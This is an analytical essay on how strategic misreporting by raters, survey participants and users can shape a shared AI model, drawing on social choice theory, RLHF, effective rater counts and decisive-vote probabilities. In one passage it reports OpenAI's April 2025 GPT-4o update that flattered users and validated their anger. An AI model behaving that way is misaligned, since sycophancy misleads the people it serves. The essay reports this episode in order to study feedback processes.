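# How much strategic misreporting matters when an AI is shared by millions of people

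## Strategic misreporting and the two arguments about scale

Companies that run AI assistants adjust them partly according to what people say they prefer, and people can misstate their preferences to get more of what they want. For example, a user might find her assistant a little too bold because it names a dose or picks a stock without first urging caution. She wants only a small change, and she honestly considers a typical bold answer "fine, slightly overconfident". But whenever the assistant asks her to rate one, she clicks "terrible", because she expects a mild complaint to have little effect among everyone else's ratings and a harsh one to move the assistant further in her direction. Many other people use the same assistant, and some like it bold. How much ratings like hers change the version everyone gets is a problem in social choice theory, the study of procedures that turn many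 people's preferences into one decision.

A principal is a person whose preferences the developer intends a shared AI to serve. A rater is a person whose judgments the developer collects and uses to shape the model. A report is any stated preference that goes into this process, such as a comparison of two answers, a rating, a vote or a survey reply. An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, the mean or the median, turns many reports into one result. A strategic misreport is a report that differs from a person's true preference and is meant to improve the outcome for that person. Careless ratings and views stated only to avoid disapproval don't count as strategic misreports.

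A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to people who label AI answers. Labeling by their true preferences must give each labeler an expected result at least as good as labeling any other way, whatever labels the others give.

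### How reports reach a shared model

The best-studied route uses paid comparisons. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer fits a scoring model to many such marks. This model assigns each answer a score u so that the predicted chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then trains the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. This is preference-based training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

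The scoring model does not take the rater's identity as an input, so one set of scores has to represent people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given many comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, an election rule that ranks options by their average rate of winning against the others. A company that trains on comparisons is therefore in effect holding an election, and raters have the same incentives to misreport as voters under Borda.

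Ordinary users also supply reports when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT added these ratings as an extra reward signal in training. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. The episode is evidence that individually trivial ratings can add up to a visible change in a model, but it doesn't show whether users rated strategically, because honest ratings could have had the same effect.

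Developers also consult people on written rules of conduct. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. After internal review, the company adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from -10 to 10. According to *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the sign of a rating meant "do this" or "avoid this", the size meant how much the participant cared, and the researchers averaged the ratings. A participant could use the trick in the opening example on this scale by entering -10 when their honest rating is -2.

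### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A developer might hope to find an aggregation rule under which honesty is always the best policy. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, proved that for most purposes there isn't one. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the exact statement. Take any rule that uses no chance and picks one winner from three or more options, and let people hold any preferences whatever. Then at least one of these is true:

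- one fixed person's favorite always wins;
- some option can never win, whatever people report;
- in some situation, someone gains by misreporting.

Few developers would accept a dictator, or a ballot with a dead option on it, which leaves the possibility of gainful misreporting.

Conitzer and Walsh illustrate strategic misreporting with an example of three voters, which can be adapted to AI raters. Suppose three raters choose what an assistant should do with risky medical questions: *answer*, *caution* (answer with a warning) or *refuse*. The option with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. One rater votes for *answer* and another for *caution*. The third likes *refuse* best, *caution* next and *answer* least. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie and *answer* wins, which is her worst outcome. If she votes for *caution* instead, *caution*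 wins two to one.

Changing the form of the ballot does not help much, because Gibbard's underlying proof covers any procedure in which people choose among actions and their choices determine the outcome. That includes star ratings and sliders as well as rankings. Adding chance does not help much either. Conitzer and Walsh cite Gibbard's later result that every strategyproof rule using chance is a lottery over rules in which either at most one person's vote counts or only two options can win. A more useful exception exists when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her ideal. Choosing the median of people's favorites is then strategyproof.

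Kleine Buening and colleagues used the theorem to show how much strategyproofness can reduce average satisfaction in RLHF. Without further assumptions about preferences, a strategyproof training method with k labelers can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, so with 40 labelers it might achieve only a fortieth. But under one existing method that isn't strategyproof, a single strategic labeler who disagrees with all the others can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

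These results are alarming, but they concern preferences that the researchers constructed to make things go wrong. The theorem is similarly limited because it guarantees only that a situation exists in which someone gains by misreporting. That situation could arise in one vote out of ten or one out of ten billion.

### When there is anything to gain

When raters choose between two options by majority rule, no rater can do better than to vote honestly. Suppose a rater prefers the cautious version of an assistant to the bold one. If her vote doesn't change the result, she loses nothing by being honest. If it does, an honest vote moves the result toward the version she prefers and a false one moves it away. The same is true of a group whose members all prefer the cautious version, since every false vote is a vote for the bold one.

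People therefore have an incentive to misreport only when they face more than a single choice between two options. A third option is enough, as the medical example showed. So is an intensity scale when responses are averaged, because a person can gain by overstating how strongly she feels. Linked questions also create an incentive. A rater comparing two answers about cooking might prefer the blunt one but mark the hedged one as better, because she expects training to carry the hedging over into medical answers, where she badly wants it. Paid comparisons can therefore give raters a reason to lie even though each has only two options, because together they shape the AI's behavior across many topics.

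Much of the arithmetic on the subject calculates the chance that one person breaks a tie between two behaviors. This chance measures her influence, not her temptation to lie, which is zero in that setting. Two-option calculations are still worth doing, because a person with no influence gains nothing from lying under any rule.

### The negligibility argument

Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, traces the idea that each voter has very little influence in a large electorate to a remark Condorcet made in 1785. Xia also quotes the economist Prasanta Pattanaik, who argued soon after the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem appeared that the mere possibility of strategic voting need not cause much worry if it is very unlikely to happen. The same argument can be applied to an AI shared by millions of people.

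1. A great many people report, and the aggregation rule gives no single report much weight.
2. One report therefore almost never changes the outcome of a vote, and it barely moves an average.
3. A strategic misreport benefits the person who makes it only by changing the result.
4. So people have next to no reason to misreport, and those who do it anyway cannot shift the result noticeably.

Conclusion: at large scale, a developer can treat reports as if they were honest.

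There are two claims here, that few people will misreport and that their misreports will have little effect. The first assumes, without saying so, that misreporting takes effort. A tiny expected gain won't move someone who has to study the rule, guess what others will report and then act against her own opinion. But misreporting takes the user in the opening example almost no effort, since "terrible" is as easy to click as "fine". The second claim requires misreports to be rare or to cancel out, because the negligible influences of a million people otherwise add up to one that isn't negligible.

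### The coalition reply

Hegel, in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), made both the negligibility point and the start of an answer to it within one paragraph. In large states, he wrote, a single vote is "of no significance where there is a multitude of electors", and so people stop voting. The election then falls into the power of "a few, of a caucus". He was worried about people staying at home and not about false votes, but the step from weak individuals to strong groups is the one that matters for a shared AI too:

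1. The reports that shape a model may come from a small pool, however many people use the model.
2. People who want the same thing can form a coalition, meaning a set of people who coordinate their reports, and a coalition can move a result that none of its members could move alone.
3. Under some rules nearly everyone gains by exaggerating, so misreports can be common without any coordination, and they cancel only if the opposing sides happen to match.

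Conclusion: strategic misreporting can change the result even where no single report decides anything.

This is consistent with Condorcet. Both sides can agree that one rating in a million has little influence, but they disagree about whether the individual is the right unit to examine. In voting theory, a person or group is pivotal if its report changes the result, given everyone else's reports. The negligibility argument establishes that individuals are rarely pivotal in large pools, and the reply is about groups.

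Xia distinguishes the margin of victory from coalitional manipulation. The margin of victory is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, regardless of their preferences. Coalitional manipulation also requires every member of the coalition to prefer the new winner. Under many common voting rules and a standard model of random votes, Xia finds that the likelihood that a group can change the winner, with or without that requirement, grows in proportion to the group's size divided by the square root of the number of voters, until it levels off. In that model, a very small share of a large electorate can have a fair chance of success.

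Researchers have not settled how well this carries over to real feedback processes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to realistic coalitions and designing data collection that users and annotators cannot steer among the field's unsolved problems.

### Three hypothetical processes

Three invented cases give the dispute concrete numbers. In the first, a developer trains a model on the judgments of 40 paid raters. In the second, it consults 1,000 people on a written rule. In the third, it collects ratings from 1,000,000 users. Each case has two versions. In the majority version, participants choose between a cautious and a bold behavior, the option with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. In the mean version, each person gives a number from 0 (as cautious as possible) to 1 (as bold as possible), and the developer sets the assistant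 to the average.

The cases assume that everyone's report has equal weight and that the developer does exactly what the result dictates. In practice, OpenAI staff reviewed the input from its 1,000 participants before it could affect the Model Spec, and thumbs ratings were one reward signal among several. Both arrangements can dilute a report's influence. A large headcount, however, can make a report seem less influential than it is. In the study that Hitzig and colleagues describe, about 1,000 people took part, but they were spread over nearly a thousand prompts, and each prompt had only about 17 raters on average.

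Someone judging a real process has to estimate:

1. who reports, how much weight each report carries, and how that pool compares with the people the model serves;
2. what one report can do, as a chance of deciding a vote or as a distance moved on a scale;
3. whether the aggregation rule gives people a reason to exaggerate or to abandon their favorite;
4. how large a coalition must be to change the result, and whether one of that size is likely to form;
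5. how many people in fact misreport when they could gain by it, how far AI tools make doing so easier, and how many misstate their views for social reasons instead;
6. whether the outcome gets worse in terms of welfare, meaning how well it satisfies people's true preferences, added up or averaged over all of them.

The question about welfare matters because strategic reports can be harmless. Conitzer and Walsh point out that when voters abandon a third candidate who has no chance, the winner may be the same as in an honest vote with a runoff. But the candidate may have no chance only because voters expect each other to switch, and the organizers never learn how popular that candidate was.

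## Counting the people whose reports shape the model

An AI can have a million users and still learn most of how it behaves from a few dozen people. In the negligibility argument, influence is divided only among those who report, so people who use an assistant without rating it or answering a survey don't dilute anyone else's report.

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the clearest published example, though an old one. It learned from the judgments of 40 contractors, whom the researchers picked with a screening test (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then used these rankings to train the model on about 31,000 prompts without human judgments. If each ranked prompt went to one contractor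 and they shared the work equally, each contractor ranked answers to about 825 prompts.

Customers supplied many of the prompts, so they influenced which situations came up, but the contractors decided which answers were good. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not to human values in general.

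Developers still pay raters, some of them specialists in fields such as medicine or programming. The number of raters for a current model is harder to find, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent accounts of how they decide on model behavior concentrate on written rules. Large user surveys don't supply the number, because survey replies count as reports only if the developer uses them to shape the model. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI for its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the foreword uses their answers to illustrate AI's benefits.

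### Consultations with about a thousand people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. After trouble with the data in pilot runs, they screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After 30 votes they could add their own statements.

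The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that this kind of training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements. Even if every vote had gone to one of those, each would have received only about 139 votes on average. So, on average, at most about a seventh of the thousand participants decided each statement.

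Votes also did not all have equal weight. The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements scoring above about 0.72. Suppose the groups make up 70% and 30% of participants, and a statement has the support of 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller. Its overall support is 81.5%, but its score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, which is below the cutoff. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is a little misleading because a sizable minority could block a statement that most participants wanted.

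The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles by Anthropic's (2023) count. They trained one research model on these and another on the company's list. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. Changing who wrote the rules thus changed the text more than the measured behavior. One reason may be that both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback data, so an earlier group of raters also shaped the model that was supposed to follow the public.

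OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec consultation had a similar number of participants, drawn from a more international pool. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. All of them had to read English. Participants judged answers to prompts that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI used a reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker to rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

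Participants could change something where these gaps existed, though each prompt had only about 17 raters. In their review, OpenAI staff were less willing to alter rules with high authority in the Spec, and they didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant. Such a consultation is worth having because it gives people a say in what the staff discuss, but it gives them less power than a vote would.

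### Written rules and AI judges

A small number of employees write the documents that these consultations inform. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text directly. Anyone at the company can comment or propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final version. Public feedback, internal problems and new products each prompt some of the updates.

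Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), has fewer principal authors. It sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors, and the author list also includes three other named people, "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors. A Lawfare podcast introduced Askell as the primary author of the text, which is more than 20,000 words long. Anthropic also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on drafts.

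Anthropic has since sought out more advisers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes might inform the constitution. No formula turns these conversations into a result, so counting the participants reveals little about anyone's influence. An idea from one session may have had more effect than a thousand votes would have. After that session, which was about how mentors act as an external conscience, researchers gave Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and they saw markedly less misaligned behavior on several internal tests.

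How a developer frames its questions also affects whose views shape the model. The anthropologist Webb Keane, interviewed for Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), objected to treating religion as a source of moral rules that a company can extract. He thinks this favors traditions built around scripture, mainly the Abrahamic ones, over faiths whose followers don't see them chiefly as systems of ethics. If he is right, inviting more groups won't correct the imbalance, because the question suits some groups better than others.

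A written rule gains further influence when an AI applies it. Anthropic uses Claude to construct training data from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses. In general, an AI judge works as follows:

1. The developer gives a model the written rules, a prompt and two or more possible answers.
2. The model ranks the answers by how well they fit the rules.
3. The developer repeats this for as many prompts as it can afford and trains on the rankings, much as it would on rankings by people.

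Suppose 40 paid raters compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and an AI judge compares another 990,000 using a text. If one sentence about medical warnings settles 1% of the judge's comparisons, the person who wrote it has determined 9,900 of them, almost as many as the 40 raters made together. Nearly all the comparisons about medical warnings then repeat one author's opinion, so a large number of comparisons doesn't mean that many people's opinions were counted.

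But the author doesn't have complete control, because the judge has to interpret the sentence. OpenAI acknowledged that its Model Spec Ranker had earlier been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Past raters, and any strategic misreports they made, can therefore influence new training through the judge. OpenAI's staff knew what the Spec was intended to mean, but they could not check the hundreds of thousands of rankings used to propose changes. Training is also imperfect, and both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents direct.

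Written rules affect strategic misreporting mainly by changing who has a reason to do it. An author who can write the rule she wants gains nothing by misstating her preference, but the people she consults might gain by misstating theirs if they expect her to compromise with them.

### The effective number of raters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect the "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view", according to Fortune. The weights determine how many people such an average represents.

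The effective number of raters is the number of equally weighted, independent raters who would give a result as stable as the actual pool gives. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights of the raters, for example how many ratings each of them submitted. Suppose each rater has one opinion on the question, and these opinions vary independently with variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)².

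An average of n equally weighted opinions has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Survey statisticians calculate Kish's effective sample size by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. For 40 raters who do equal amounts of work, it is 40. If ten of them each do seven times as much work as each of the other thirty, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 520, so the effective number is 10,000 / 520, or about 19. Errors that raters share reduce it further.

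The difference can be far larger with ratings from users, because users choose how often to rate. Suppose a developer collects a million ratings in a year. Two hundred enthusiasts submit 4,000 each, about eleven a day, and 200,000 other people submit one each. The squared weights add up to about 3.2 billion. Dividing the square of the total number of ratings, a trillion, by that sum gives an effective number of about 312 raters.

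Now suppose the dispute is whether the assistant should urge caution before naming a drug dose, and only 300 of the million ratings concern such answers. Five of the enthusiasts constantly ask about medicines and supply 50 of these ratings each, while 50 other people supply one each. The effective number for this question is 300² / 12,550, or about 7.

| Ratings counted | People | Ratings | Effective number |
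|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 200,200 | 1,000,000 | 312 |
| All, at most 10 per person | 200,200 | 202,000 | 185,000 |
| Drug doses only | 55 | 300 | 7 |
| Drug doses only, at most 10 per person | 55 | 100 | 18 |

Limiting how much each person can contribute is an easy way to keep anyone from dominating the pool as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar with prompts, accepting no more than 200 from any one user ID. But a cap doesn't add ratings to a question that few people have rated, and people can get around it by opening more accounts.

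Seven is probably too low for the dose question. A scoring model generalizes, so ratings of answers about cooking or tax can also affect how cautious the assistant is about medicines. The more training carries over from one topic to another, the closer the effective number gets to the 312 for the whole pool, which is still far below a million. Nobody can say how close it gets without experiments on the actual model.

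The formula measures stability, and it can understate the power of one dominant rater. Suppose one person has 51 votes and 49 others have one each. The effective number is about 3.8, even though the person with 51 votes decides everything under majority rule. Someone judging a real process should therefore ask for the largest individual weights on the disputed question as well as the effective number.

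The weights are equal in the three hypothetical processes, so the effective numbers are the headcounts. A real system that collects a million thumbs ratings might behave more like the process with 40 raters.

### What a developer can do with a small pool

A low number isn't necessarily a bad sign. A developer can screen 40 people, train them, pay them to take care and check their work. It can't easily do any of this with a million anonymous accounts.

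Checking is the most useful of these against strategic misreports. Suppose a developer gives all 40 raters the same 20 pairs of answers, each with a cautious and a bold option, and a typical rater prefers the cautious one about half the time. If her choices are independent, she has less than one chance in a million of choosing caution all 20 times. The developer could therefore easily spot a rater who marks down every bold answer to pull the model her way, but not a user who marks down one bold answer for the same reason, because a single click doesn't show a pattern.

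But this check detects unusual preferences, some of which are sincere. A rater who honestly wants caution every time would produce the same record as one who is exaggerating. If the developer dismisses both, it protects the result from manipulation but also removes a minority view. Screening has a similar effect if the test rewards agreement with the researchers.

There is some evidence that results from a small pool of raters can hold beyond it. Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's answers to labelers who had produced none of its training data. These labelers preferred them to the answers of GPT-3, the earlier model, about as often as the original contractors did, so InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people. The researchers called for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about the right behavior. Such disagreement matters here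 because raters who all want the same answer have little reason to misreport.

Outsiders can check some of this work too. Huang and colleagues published their participants' anonymized votes and the code that selected the principles, and OpenAI released the data from its 2025 consultation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers, which seems true of the finished text. The programmer Simon Willison noticed, in *Claude's new constitution*, that Anthropic lists the outside contributors who helped review the constitution.

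The conversations behind a published AI constitution are harder for the public to inspect than the text itself. Anthropic has brought in dozens of religious scholars for private meetings, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Many of the scholars signed agreements not to reveal the company's unpublished research, and key parts of many conversations were confidential. The public can read the constitution and still not know which adviser argued for which sentence, or whether that adviser overstated the case.

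## Calculating one person's influence

In a pool of 40 equally weighted raters, each has a fortieth of the votes. But a vote changes a majority decision only when everyone else is almost evenly split, and philosophers and political scientists disagree widely about how likely that is in a large election.

Suppose a rater is choosing between the cautious and the bold behavior. Her influence is the amount by which her choice changes the chance that caution wins. If the number of other raters is even, her vote matters only when they tie, and then it decides the outcome, so her influence equals the chance of a tie. If the number is odd, her vote matters when either side leads by one. It then has half the effect, because it can only turn a defeat into a coin toss or a coin toss into a victory. But there are two such situations instead of one, so her influence is about the same.

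### Coin-toss models

One of the earliest estimates, which the lawyer John Banzhaf used in 1965, treats every other voter as a fair coin. With n other voters there are 2^n equally likely patterns of votes, and n! / ((n/2)! × (n/2)!) of them are ties. Dividing the second number by the first, and using the standard approximation for large factorials, gives

chance of a tie ≈ √(2 / (πn)) ≈ 0.8 / √n.

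If a million voters each decide by coin toss, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. The chance is this high because the gap between the two sides is typically only around √n votes, where n is the number of voters, so a tie is one of about √n likely results.

The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model in 2011 to argue that a vote is practically worthless. He assumed 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 US presidential election, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate. Changing the coin's bias from one half to s multiplies the chance of a tie by (4s(1−s))^(n/2). When s is 0.505, the number in brackets is 0.9999, but the exponent is about 61 million, so the chance of a tie drops to something like 1 in 10^2,659.

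Brennan also supposed that the better candidate's victory was worth $33 billion to the public. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, points out that one vote in this example has an expected benefit of over a million dollars if the bias is exactly 50%. At 50.5%, the expected benefit is thousands of orders of magnitude less than a penny. A model this sensitive to half a percentage point is no use for estimating the value of a real vote.

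Both versions assume the analyst knows the coin's bias exactly, but real forecasts miss by whole percentage points. Brennan's version leaves almost no room for such errors. Barnett calculates that it gives a candidate who trails by one point less than 1 chance in 10^2,652 of winning or tying. Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* gives a counterexample from Victoria, Australia. In a 1985 election with about 2.5 million voters, control of the state's upper house came down to one province where any additional vote would have settled the matter. Banzhaf's version errs the other way, and Ord cites studies of real elections that found its estimates too high.

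The estimate is less extreme when the true level of support is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In a large electorate of n voters, the vote count is then about equally likely to be any of the 0.2n values in that range, so the chance of a tie is about 5/n, or 1 in 200,000 for a million voters.

### Ord's lower bound

Ord's own method needs only the number of other voters, n, and the underdog's chance of winning, p. It also assumes that the forecast has a single peak, meaning that results never become more likely as they get further from the most likely one.

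1. The peak can't be on both sides of a tie. On at least one side, therefore, results never become less likely as they get closer to a tie.
2. That side contains n/2 possible results. Their total probability is p if it is the side where the underdog wins, and at least p if it is the side where the favorite wins.
3. A tie is at least as likely as each of those results, and so at least as likely as their average, which is at least p divided by n/2.

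This gives

chance of a decisive vote ≥ 2p/n.

The bound is 1/n in an even race and 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance. Barnett independently found a similar argument and reached a bound five times as high, 10p/n, by also assuming that if the favorite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that the winning margin is under ten points. He checked this assumption against US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The polling leader lost 12 of them, and the margin was under ten points in 11 of those.

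For the majority versions of the three hypothetical processes, the estimates are:

| Assumption about the other votes | 40 raters | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fair coins | 1 in 8 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Coins with a 50.5% bias | 1 in 8 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Ord's bound, even race | at least 1 in 40 | at least 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ord's bound, underdog at 10% | at least 1 in 200 | at least 1 in 5,000 | at least 1 in 5,000,000 |

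Among 40 raters it hardly matters whether the coin's bias is 50% or 50.5%. Among a million users it matters more than anything else.

The single peak describes an observer's forecast of the total, which could have one peak even if users were split between those who love caution and those who hate it. The forecast has two peaks when the observer expects a landslide but doesn't know which way it will go. Suppose an online campaign might urge people to mark down bold answers, and caution would get about 70% with the campaign and about 30% without it. Either side could easily win, but a tie is very unlikely. Ord considers such a forecast implausible before an election. It seems less implausible for a rating button, since anyone can organize a campaign to influence the ratings.

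The bound is also of little use for lopsided questions. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, the statistician Andrew Gelman noted that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below 1 in 20 million, even though at most about 20 million people vote there. This doesn't contradict Ord, because the underdog in California has almost no chance of winning.

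Ord's figure is only a minimum, which is a more important limit for the negligibility argument. It rules out a number as small as Brennan's in a competitive race, but it can't show that anyone's influence is small. If a developer knew that each of a million users was independently as likely to choose caution as boldness, the fair-coin figure of 1 in 1,250 would be right. Hardly anyone knows that much in advance, so a few times 1/n is a reasonable guess for a large vote that either side could win.

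### Forecasts for real elections

For the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used a poll-based forecast instead of a theoretical model. American voters choose a president state by state, so a vote matters only if it decides a state and that state decides the election. The forecast consisted of 10,000 simulated elections in which polling errors in different states could go the same way. For each state, the researchers:

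1. counted how often the national winner depended on that state;
2. took the simulations in which the state could matter, and estimated the chance of an exact tie there from the average and spread of its vote margin;
3. multiplied the two probabilities.

The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. California had an 18% chance of being crucial, but only a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie if it was. New Hampshire had under a 1% chance of being crucial, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was.

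The estimates depend much less on the assumed curve in close states than in safe ones. In Ohio, replacing a normal curve with one that allows for more surprises changed the estimate by about a tenth. In the District of Columbia, where one party always wins easily, the same replacement changed it from 5 in 10^85 to 2 in 10^12. Any very precise claim about one person's influence on a lopsided question probably comes from the assumed curve rather than from evidence.

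The 2024 election was closer. The forecasting site 538 (2024) rated it nearly even on the eve of the vote, with polling margins of 2.1 points or less in all seven swing states. This forecast can be used with Ord's bound to roughly estimate the chance that one vote would decide the election. In an evenly contested state with 5 million voters, a voter had at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the state. If the state then had a 10% chance of deciding the presidency, her chance of deciding the election was at least 1 in 50 million.

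Feedback on an AI can also pass through several stages. If a user has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of deciding a poll, and the developer follows such polls one time in four, her chance of deciding how the assistant behaves is 1 in 4 million.

### Influence on an average

In the mean versions of the three processes, a person's report affects the result even without a tie. Changing it from one end of the 0-to-1 scale to the other always moves the result by 1/n, which is 0.025 with 40 raters, 0.001 with 1,000 people and 0.000001 with a million users. Most misreports move the result less. If a user's ideal is 0.3 and she reports 0 to pull the average toward caution, she lowers it by 0.3/n compared with an honest report.

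In an even race, Ord's bound and the largest possible shift in the mean are both 1/n. One person has a small chance of changing the outcome completely under majority rule, whereas she is certain to shift it by a tiny amount if the mean is used.

A change of one millionth in boldness still counts, even though no user could notice it. Suppose the developer can set boldness only in steps of 0.01. A shift of one millionth then usually does nothing, but it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of tipping the average into the next step, which changes the assistant by 0.01. On average, the change is still one millionth.

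### What a lie adds to an honest report

A person deciding whether to misreport should compare the effects of a false report with those of an honest one. With three or more options, the false report can do better. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures this advantage by how many extra copies of her honest ballot a voter would need to be sure of a result at least as good as her best lie could bring.

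When the option with the most first-choice votes wins, misreporting can, in the worst case, help a voter as much as adding honest ballots equal to about half the electorate, or 20 ballots among 40 raters and 500,000 among a million users. This happens when no one else supports her favorite and two other options are nearly tied. She can decide which of the two wins by voting for it instead of her favorite, while extra honest ballots don't help her until her favorite catches up with the leaders.

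Under Borda count, a lie is worth at most m − 2 extra honest ballots, where m is the number of options, however many people vote. Training an AI on comparisons can amount to a Borda election. If a developer used Borda count to combine rankings of four answers, like the ones OpenAI's participants gave, a lie would be worth at most two extra honest ballots. So if three honest ballots have a negligible effect, one dishonest ballot does too. Berker and colleagues also proved that no rule can guarantee a limit below m − 2 for electorates of every size if it treats voters equally and lets any option win.

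This supports the negligibility argument, but only when there are few options. An assistant can answer a prompt in a practically unlimited number of ways, so if every possible answer counts as an option, m − 2 is enormous and the guarantee is weak.

### Whether a tiny gain keeps people honest

To test whether tiny influence leads to honest reports, suppose the user whose ideal is 0.3 finds the assistant too bold, and each hundredth of the scale that it moves toward caution is worth $1 to her. By reporting 0 instead of 0.3, she gains 75 cents in the pool of 40, 3 cents in the pool of 1,000, and 0.003 cents among a million users.

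Economists find it puzzling that self-interested people vote at all for gains this small, since going to the polls takes time. But this user is about to rate the answer anyway, so the cost of reporting cancels out of the comparison. She gains by misreporting whenever

her influence × what the change is worth to her > the extra cost of a false report.

That extra burden has two main parts. One is working out what to say. Berker and colleagues describe why this can be hard in an election. Finding the best false ballot can take an impractical amount of computation, the ballot can backfire if the voter guesses wrong about other people's votes, and those people may be strategizing too. A user who wants a more cautious assistant and expects the average to be too bold has none of these problems, because she can just choose the most cautious end of the scale.

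The other part is discomfort at lying. She would gain only three thousandths of a cent, so even slight discomfort is enough to keep her honest. Some people will feel it, but others may not think of a harsh rating as a lie, just as they wouldn't think it a lie to tell a friend that a mediocre film was terrible.

When the gain from misreporting is this small, other motives, such as habit, conscience or the pleasure of venting, will determine whether people report honestly. The negligibility argument therefore has to assume that these motives mostly favor accurate reports. That may well be true of a carefully worded survey, but it is harder to believe of a thumbs-down button that people press when they are annoyed.

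Some theorists assume that voters ignore gains below a certain size. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) explains why the choice of size matters. Earlier research had found promising voting rules for people who ignore gains of around 1/n, where n is the number of voters. But if people ignore only gains far smaller than 1/n², Gibbard's impossibility result still applies. With a million users, 1/n² is one trillionth, and the paper argues that even a gain that small may be too large to ignore in some settings.

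### People who care about everyone affected

So far the user has counted only her own benefit. If she cares about everyone who uses the assistant, a larger user base makes the result more important but also makes her vote less likely to decide it.

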